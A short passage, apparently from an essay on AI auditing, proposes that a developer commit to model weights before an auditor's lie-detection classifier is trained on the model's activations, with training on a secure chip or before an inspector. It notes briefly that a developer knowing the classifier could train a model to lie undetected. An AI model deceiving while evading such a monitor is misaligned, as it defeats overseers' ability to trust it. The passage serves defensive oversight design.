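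The developer should also commit to the model's weights before the classifier is trained, because a developer that knew the classifier in advance could train its model to lie without raising the score. The classifier must then be trained on that model's activations, which the auditor does not have. The two sides can agree on public training examples and a procedure, and the developer can run the training on a secure chip or in front of an inspector. The conversations that Hollinsworth and colleagues released would suit this, because their labels depend only on what each conversation contains and therefore apply to any model. Each new version of the model would need a new classifier.

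*Position* (2026) argues that researchers should disclose the assumptions behind their claims about what happens inside a model. One common assumption is that a few units or a small part of the activations hold the relevant information. If the agreement lists such assumptions, the hospital's experts can test them when they dispute a reading, even though they cannot dispute the proof of the score.
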